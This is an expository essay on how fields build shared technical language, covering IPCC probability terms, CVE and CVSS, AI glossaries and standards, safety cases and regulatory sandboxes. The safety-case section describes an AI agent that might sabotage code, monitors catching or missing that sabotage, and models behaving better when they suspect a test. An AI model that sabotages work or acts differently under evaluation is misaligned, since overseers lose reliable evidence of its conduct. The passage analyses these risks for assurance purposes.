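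In a paper for a panel meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) proposed letting authors be more precise when they had good data. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, an author could narrow it by writing "Likely (65%–75%)". Budescu also expected numbers to help readers of other languages. But the panel's 2021 report on physical science still explained the terms in a footnote to the summary, much like the table that the second group in the 2009 experiment could consult. Printing a range every time would make long sentences longer, and it might suggest more precision than an expert judgement deserves. Still, these drawbacks seem less serious than being misunderstood in a summary that politicians and journalists read.

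The panel's likelihoods may not all mean the same thing. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that they come from both frequentist and Bayesian statistics. Frequentist methods concern how often a procedure would give a certain result if repeated many times. Bayesian methods concern how strongly someone should believe a claim, given the evidence and their prior beliefs. Dethier therefore concludes that the likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis under some suitable method. Climate scientists can apparently use a shared scale without agreeing on what a probability is.

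### Shared names for software flaws

Security engineers in the 1990s had trouble telling whether they were talking about the same flaw. A well-known flaw in "phf", a sample phone-book program that came with some web servers, had a different name at each security company and in each public warning. A company that ran two scanning tools could not easily tell whether they had found two flaws or the same one twice.

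In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, proposed a common list of security flaws. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened that September with 321 entries. The phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067, so anyone could connect one company's report of it to another's.

MITRE deliberately kept the list simple. An entry needed little more than a number, a short description and a reference to a public source. MITRE called the list a dictionary rather than a database, and left others to answer questions such as how dangerous a flaw was or how to repair it. Competing companies could therefore adopt the numbers without giving up the information they sold.

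It can be hard to decide what counts as one flaw, because a single mistake may appear in ten places in a program, or in ten products that share code. Under the rules, each problem that developers can fix independently normally gets its own number. Hundreds of organisations, mostly software makers, now use these rules to assign numbers for their own products, and MITRE handles many of the remaining cases.

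People who disagree with an entry can appeal, and the system can mark it "disputed". In August 2023, an entry, CVE-2020-19909, appeared for a bug that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had fixed years earlier. The bug affected only users who set curl to wait weeks before retrying a failed transfer, and the maintainers did not consider it a security problem. The US National Vulnerability Database had scored it 9.8 out of 10. After the maintainers protested, the entry stayed but gained a note that many people saw no direct security impact, and the database cut the score to 3.3. The maintainers then joined the organisations that assign CVE numbers, which gave them control over entries for curl.

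CVE has done what its founders wanted. Scanners, software makers' warnings and government alerts all use its numbers, and the system issued about 40,000 of them in 2024. Its maintainers had to change the format in 2014 because four digits were no longer enough for a year's flaws. Its weak point is its reliance on government funding. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to run out, and the US cybersecurity agency extended it only at the last moment. Security companies and European authorities started planning alternatives, which could eventually lead to one flaw having several names again.

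### Scoring how bad a flaw is

Most organisations rate the severity of a vulnerability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), since a CVE number doesn't show severity. CVSS produces a "base score" from 0 to 10. It dates from 2005 and belongs to FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 is a good example. It was in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. An attacker could send a malformed request and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, a rater answers a series of questions and looks up a value for each answer:

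| Question | Answer for Heartbleed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much secret information leaks? | High | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker alter data? | No | 0 |
| Can the attacker shut the system down? | No | 0 |

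The first four values measure how easy the attack is, and the last three measure its impact. The formula for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595

Base score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

A score from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as "High". The answer about secret information is debatable, however, because an attacker could not choose which part of the memory to receive, and that is one sign of a "Low" loss. Choosing "Low" reduces the value from 0.56 to 0.22, the impact to 1.412 and the score to 5.3, which is "Medium". "High" is the better answer because a stolen encryption key is so damaging, but a careful rater could have chosen "Low". Under the earlier version 2, the National Vulnerability Database scored Heartbleed at only 5.0.

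Julia Wunder and colleagues studied such differences in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). They asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw, and the raters disagreed with one another on some of the questions. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave flaws from the first study a different severity rating than they had before. Most of the users knew about the problems and still considered the system useful.

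A more serious problem is what organisations do with the score. FIRST's guide to version 3.1 states that the system measures severity, not risk. The base score does not include the probability that anyone will attack, or what a particular company would lose. Suppose a company has two flaws, with these invented figures:

| | Base score | Chance of attack this month | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
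|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 9.8 | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Flaw B | 7.5 | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

A company that prioritizes flaws by base score will fix flaw A first, although flaw B is 20 times as costly on average. Labs' capability thresholds have a similar problem because they also leave out the probability of an attack.

Many rules nevertheless treat the score as a measure of urgency. Under the payment-card industry's security standard, a company generally fails an external scan if any flaw scores 4.0 or more. A 2019 directive gave US civilian agencies 15 days to fix "critical" flaws on internet-connected systems and 30 days to fix "high" ones. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested this kind of policy in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014) by comparing flaws that attackers had used with similar ones that they had not. They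 concluded that fixing a flaw merely because it had a high score was equivalent to choosing at random, and that evidence of attackers trading a tool for the flaw was a much better guide.

That study used version 2 of the system, and the rules were more sensible than its result suggests. When they were written, there was little public information about which flaws attackers were likely to use, while a score was free, covered nearly every flaw and was easy for an auditor to check. Better information has since changed practice. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency began publishing a list of flaws that attackers had used, with deadlines for fixing them, and noted that these made up fewer than 4% of known flaws. FIRST now also supports a separate system that estimates the probability of an attack within 30 days. Both measures add information about likelihood, the part of "risk" that the score left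 out, without requiring anyone to change what "severity" meant.

### Conditions for a working shared language

The tools people rely on most usually have a narrow task, an organization that maintains the terms, consequences for misusing them, and people fluent in both groups' languages.

| | Narrow task | Maintaining body | Cost to misuse | People fluent in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese glossary | Partly: translation for meetings | Two committees, few later additions | None | Yes |
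| Five-power glossary | No joint task | Working group, one revision | None | Yes, but governments decide |
| INES | Yes: rating one event | Two international agencies | Embarrassment | Officials yes, public no |
| IPCC terms | Yes: rating one finding | The IPCC | For authors, not for readers | Authors yes, many readers no |
| CVE | Yes: naming one flaw | MITRE and partners | Practical, and immediate | Yes |
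| CVSS | Yes, but users stretch it | FIRST | Small for whoever misuses it | Partly |

Misusing a CVE number soon causes problems for whoever does it, even if nobody punishes them. An engineer who uses the wrong number will look up the wrong repair, and a company that invents its own numbers will find they do not work in its customers' tools. The harm from misusing a CVSS score falls on someone else or comes much later. For example, an auditor who fails a company over a harmless flaw with a score of 4.3 has followed the rule, and the company pays for the wasted work.

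Fluency matters most when experts have a large audience. The American and Chinese scientists had colleagues who could explain what a word meant on the other side, which is a kind of interactional expertise. Most readers of a climate report have no such colleague. Printing the percentage beside the word is a simple substitute, and the experiments suggest it helps but does not solve the problem completely.

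A shared technical language needs more than a body to maintain it. All six tools have or had one, including the five-power glossary. Maintenance can also fail for reasons unrelated to language. MITRE's contract, for example, nearly lapsed.

These are only six cases, and the conditions may seem more important than they are because some of the tasks were easier than others. It is easier to name a software flaw than to agree on what counts as a threat between nuclear powers, so CVE might have succeeded and the five-power glossary failed even if their institutions had been equally good. The parties' interests matter too, because governments that want to cooperate will tend to create both a joint task and the words for it.

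New START, the 2010 arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, suggests that the task still matters. Under its limits, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more. Neither air force would have accepted this as a description of a bomber. Like the equivalent circuits of wartime radar, the rule left out most of what each side knew. But inspectors could count bombers, and the rule was legally binding on both governments.

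## Glossaries, standards and shared documents for AI

New START relied on one crude rule that inspectors could apply. People who write AI glossaries usually want a vocabulary for the whole field, so they must decide how to handle words that already have several meanings. Some list all the meanings, and others choose one.

### Printing every definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a glossary of trustworthy AI in early 2022. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes how it grew from about 150 terms that May to about 500 by the autumn. Two of the four authors worked at NIST and two at the firm BNH.AI, and students at Johns Hopkins University helped them find terms. The authors preferred definitions from standards, textbooks and journals, but also used journalism and websites.

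Each term can have up to five definitions, because the goal is "not to declare one specific meaning". The entry for "accuracy", for example, includes both closeness to the true value and the percentage of correct predictions. But only 218 of the 511 terms have more than one definition, so readers see no disagreement about the other 293. "Alignment" is one of these, although its single definition, from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, covers both the technical and the moral question.

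The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* does something similar for names of very capable systems, such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI". This literature review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms without recommending any over the others. It explains that the definitions vary largely because they serve different purposes. Engineers define AI to build it, social scientists to study its effects, and legislators to decide what a law covers. A definition that suits one group may be useless to another. The review mostly sets aside "aligned AI" and "trustworthy AI", which describe the kind of AI people would like to have.

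### Agreeing on one definition

In May 2023 the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a joint list of 65 terms, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For most terms, it prints a European definition beside an American one, followed by the version both sides accepted.

For "safety", the European column quotes a paper led by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The paper describes AI safety as the problem of accidents, which happen when developers give a system the wrong objective or make other mistakes. The American column quotes an international standard, under which a system should not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". The two sides chose the standard's definition, so discrimination counts as a safety problem only if it endangers one of those four things.

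An annex lists 41 "pending" terms, including "risk", "harm", "misuse", "deployment" and "artificial intelligence" itself. The experts set these aside to avoid interfering with legislation. This was sensible, since the AI Act was still being negotiated, but it made the list least useful for the most important terms.

Six experts prepared the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's glossary of AI terms: three from NIST, one from the European Commission and two from European research organisations. They asked for comments on the first edition, received 34 contributions in four weeks, and discarded those about pending terms. They then added 13 terms and amended 24, but the glossary still did not include "risk" or "harm". The experts took the absence of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as evidence of "an emerging consensus". It could equally mean that few people had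 strong views on terms such as "scalability".

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known by its number, 22989, carries more weight. An international standards committee wrote it. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in 2023, and their rules require the national standards organisations of 34 countries to implement it.

Even so, it did not settle what "AI" means. NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (March 2026) lists four official definitions. The ISO/IEC definition and a 2020 US statute both refer to "human-defined objectives". The OECD's 2024 definition refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which can include an aim that a system learned in training but nobody stated. The second EU–US edition uses the OECD's wording.

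Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that the International AI Safety Report "doesn't push a single definition of AI safety". Yoshua Bengio led the interim edition of May 2024, with contributions from scientists in 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. Leaving the definition open probably made it easier for so many countries to take part, because scientists can agree that a test is unreliable even if they disagree about whether censorship is a safety measure.

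### "Robustness" side by side

The definitions of "robustness" overlap more than those of "safety", but they still conflict.

| Document | What robustness requires |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness (the American column) | Performance holds up under "a variety of circumstances" |
| Technical report on neural networks | Performance holds up under any circumstances |
| EU expert group's checklist (the European column) | Technical robustness, plus attention to the social setting |
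| EU–US agreed definition | Performance under a variety of circumstances, plus attention to the social setting |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies |

All five definitions are at least partly about a system that keeps working when conditions are not ideal, but they differ on which conditions count. The tumour classifier whose accuracy fell from 94% to 81% on a new scanner fails if it must work under "any circumstances", but it might pass under "a variety of circumstances" if its maker picked other circumstances to test. The EU–US definition combines the two columns, so an engineer and a rights group can each find the half they wanted.

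The EU–US list defines "resilience" to include the ability to withstand deliberate attacks, which the AI Act puts under cybersecurity. A developer who used the list to interpret "resilient" in Article 15(4) of the Act would therefore misread the term.

There is no agreed transatlantic glossary entry for "risk". Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI, quotes the definition in NIST's risk-management framework. Much like the AI Act's definition, it combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, but those consequences can be "positive, negative, or both", as in ISO 31000. An American company's risk register might therefore list a chance of higher sales, which a European safety assessment would not include.

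### Who maintains the glossaries and who uses them

On the web page for its *Glossary*, NIST still offers a spreadsheet in "beta format" and promises a final release "at a later date". The EU–US list may no longer be updated. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) dates the second edition to April 2024, and NIST did not mention the list in its overview of standards work two years later. The Institute for Law & AI calls its review a snapshot, so updates are unlikely. However, a committee is amending the international standard to cover generative AI, and the International AI Safety Report had a new edition in 2026.

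People use these documents mostly as a source of wording. For "accountability", the *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, cites both NIST's glossary and the EU–US list. *AI Technology Concepts*, a machine-readable vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, is based partly on ISO/IEC 22989. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes nearly all its definitions from NIST. *Glossary additions* from HITRUST, a company that certifies information security, also draws heavily on NIST but alters some definitions to fit the company's programme.

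This copying can defeat NIST's purpose of showing how definitions vary. North Carolina's glossary gives only one definition of "trustworthy AI", as most readers of a state glossary would want. HITRUST marks its changes, but a hospital and a state agency could still both cite NIST and use different wording.

Other groups have written their own glossaries. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published *Key terms for AI governance* in 2023 and has updated it several times. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wrote its *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) to address what it called an "absence of shared, sector-specific language" in healthcare. It appeared three years after NIST's glossary, which suggests that a general glossary had not met the need. People who ignore an AI glossary usually face no consequences, unlike engineers who use the wrong CVE number.

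### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has more direct consequences because somebody uses it to decide whether the system goes into service. American nuclear regulation has a well-developed equivalent. Engineers must show that a new reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and an official guide sets out acceptable methods and assumptions.

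Suppose a lab wants an AI agent to carry out 100,000 programming tasks a month on the lab's own software. It has to argue that the agent will rarely sabotage the work. With invented figures, the argument might go like this:

1. Testers gave the agent 3,000 similar tasks and found no sabotage. When an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.
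2. At that rate, the agent could sabotage up to 100 tasks a month.
3. In other tests, a monitoring program caught 90% of the sabotage that testers had planted, so up to 10 cases a month could go unnoticed.
4. Engineers review important code before anyone uses it, so the lab considers 10 cases acceptable.

The assumptions are harder to check than the arithmetic. Step 1 fails if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, as several models did in 2026. Step 3 fails if real sabotage looks different from planted sabotage, and Anthropic's monitors did miss the Mythos 5 incident.

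People at the lab would read the case to decide what to fix. If they improved the monitor's success rate from 90% to 99%, the 10 unnoticed cases would fall to 1. A regulator would look at step 4 and ask who decided that 10 was acceptable. An outside critic would probably start by pointing out that the case covers sabotage but not, for instance, biased code in a hiring product, and that the lab wrote both the argument and most of the evidence.

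Researchers who study the theory of AI would see step 1 as raising an open question about when behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use. Some of them have proposed the safety case as a boundary object for this reason. Evaluators would build cases from the tests they have, theorists would work on the assumptions behind those tests, and policymakers would write the finished form into law. None of these groups would have to adopt the others' methods or agree on what "safety" means in general.

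The proposal meets Star's stricter standard better than the word "safety" does, because the groups would have a joint task. But it has no equivalent of Grinnell's rules for labelling specimens. The nuclear guide specifies what counts as good evidence, and AI has nothing as detailed. The proposal's supporters concede that nobody can yet write a sound safety case for very advanced systems.

An incomplete safety case could still be useful, because the people writing it have to state what they are relying on. A safety case for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have needed the claim that the test machines had no internet access, along with evidence for it, which would have given somebody a reason to check.

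### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox brings a developer and a regulator together before either has finalised its documents. Financial regulators have used sandboxes since 2016 to let companies test new products under supervision. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI. A company applies, agrees a plan with the national authority, tests its system with the authority's guidance, and receives written proof that it took part. An exit report records what the company and the authority learned.

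Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use the example of a small company developing recruitment software. The company has to turn the Act's general wording into design choices and tests, while the authority contributes legal interpretation. Over several rounds, the two may reach a provisional view of what counts as enough robustness or human oversight for that product. If the authority publishes the exit report, other companies can use the same interpretation.

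This account is theoretical, but Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite two exercises in which people tried to apply draft or adopted rules. In one, more than fifty companies worked through requirements of the AI Act on an online forum and found problems with the clarity and feasibility of those on risk management, transparency and human oversight. In the other, companies, civil-society groups and technical experts drafted compliance documents for the human-oversight requirement. The participants complained about vague wording but liked having room for different points of view.

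*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool the team built for sandboxes. It helps users match legal requirements to tests, run the tests, view the results on a shared dashboard and produce a report. The team wanted developers and regulators to interpret results together, because what a number means depends heavily on where the system is used. A system that detects objects with 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but far too unreliable for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

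They showed the tool to possible users in three rounds:

| Round | Participants | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 people at a technology conference | Only technical users really understood it |
| First prototype | 40 people at an AI festival; 60 at a workshop for authorities and EU initiatives | Too technical; some companies need only light checks, and some cannot classify their own system |
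| Second prototype | 30 people at a conference session; 40 in individual discussions | Well received by technical and non-technical users |

The first two rounds clearly improved the design. The team added simple checklists for lower-risk products and a form that helps users describe their system. The last result is harder to interpret, because people can like a demonstration without understanding one another better. A stronger test would be to ask a developer and a regulator separately what a result means, before and after they use the tool. Landa-Oregi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet used the tool in a working sandbox, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from publishing quotations or individual cases.

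The tool also has roles only for developers, technical experts and authorities. It has none for a rejected job applicant or a group that might speak for one. If a company and an official work out what "fair" means for a hiring product, the people it ranks may see only a summary afterwards. Companies could also choose whichever sandbox is easiest, a danger the European Parliament has raised.

### The case against fixing terms early

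A legal definition determines whom a law applies to, so a committee that writes one may be making a political choice. Chatham House argues that governments' definitions of safety reflect their political values and will never fully match. The Institute for Law & AI adds that courts in many countries give words their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not read "frontier AI" as specialists do. But if legislators leave a term undefined, as they did with "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act, the choice passes to whoever applies the law, who may not have to answer to voters as legislators do.

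Large companies can afford to send more people to standards committees. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite researchers who warn that committees may therefore put requirements that are cheap to test and suit the market ahead of stronger protection of rights. Governments also have interests in standards. NIST's slides describe standards work as a way to ensure American leadership and resist "adversaries' growing influence".

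NIST is trying to widen participation through a pilot called Zero Drafts. It picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and collects public comments before it submits the text to a standards body. The four original topics included concepts and terms for AI systems, and NIST is producing documents on two of them. People can comment without joining a committee or travelling to meetings. NIST does not pay them for their time, so well-funded organisations will probably still send the most detailed comments.

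Many standards are behind a paywall, though people who don't write them may still need to read them. ISO lets anyone read the definitions in its standards online, so the problem is smaller for vocabulary than for requirements. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release. The ruling strengthens the argument for free access to the AI standards once they exist.

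The last objection is that the field will outgrow its definitions. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", defined as machines capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations a second. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. ISO/IEC 22989 came out a few months before ChatGPT and already needs its amendment on generative AI. The EU–US list did not include "prompt" until its second edition.

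Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think overly specific standards would make this worse, because each new kind of system would need another document. They still want legal certainty in the long run, and they warn against using uncertainty as an excuse for deliberately vague rules. They suggest fixing a common core and leaving detailed metrics and thresholds open. For the tumour classifier, a standard could now define robustness as stable performance under changes that the provider must name. A separate document, which a committee revises every year, could list the scanners to test and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
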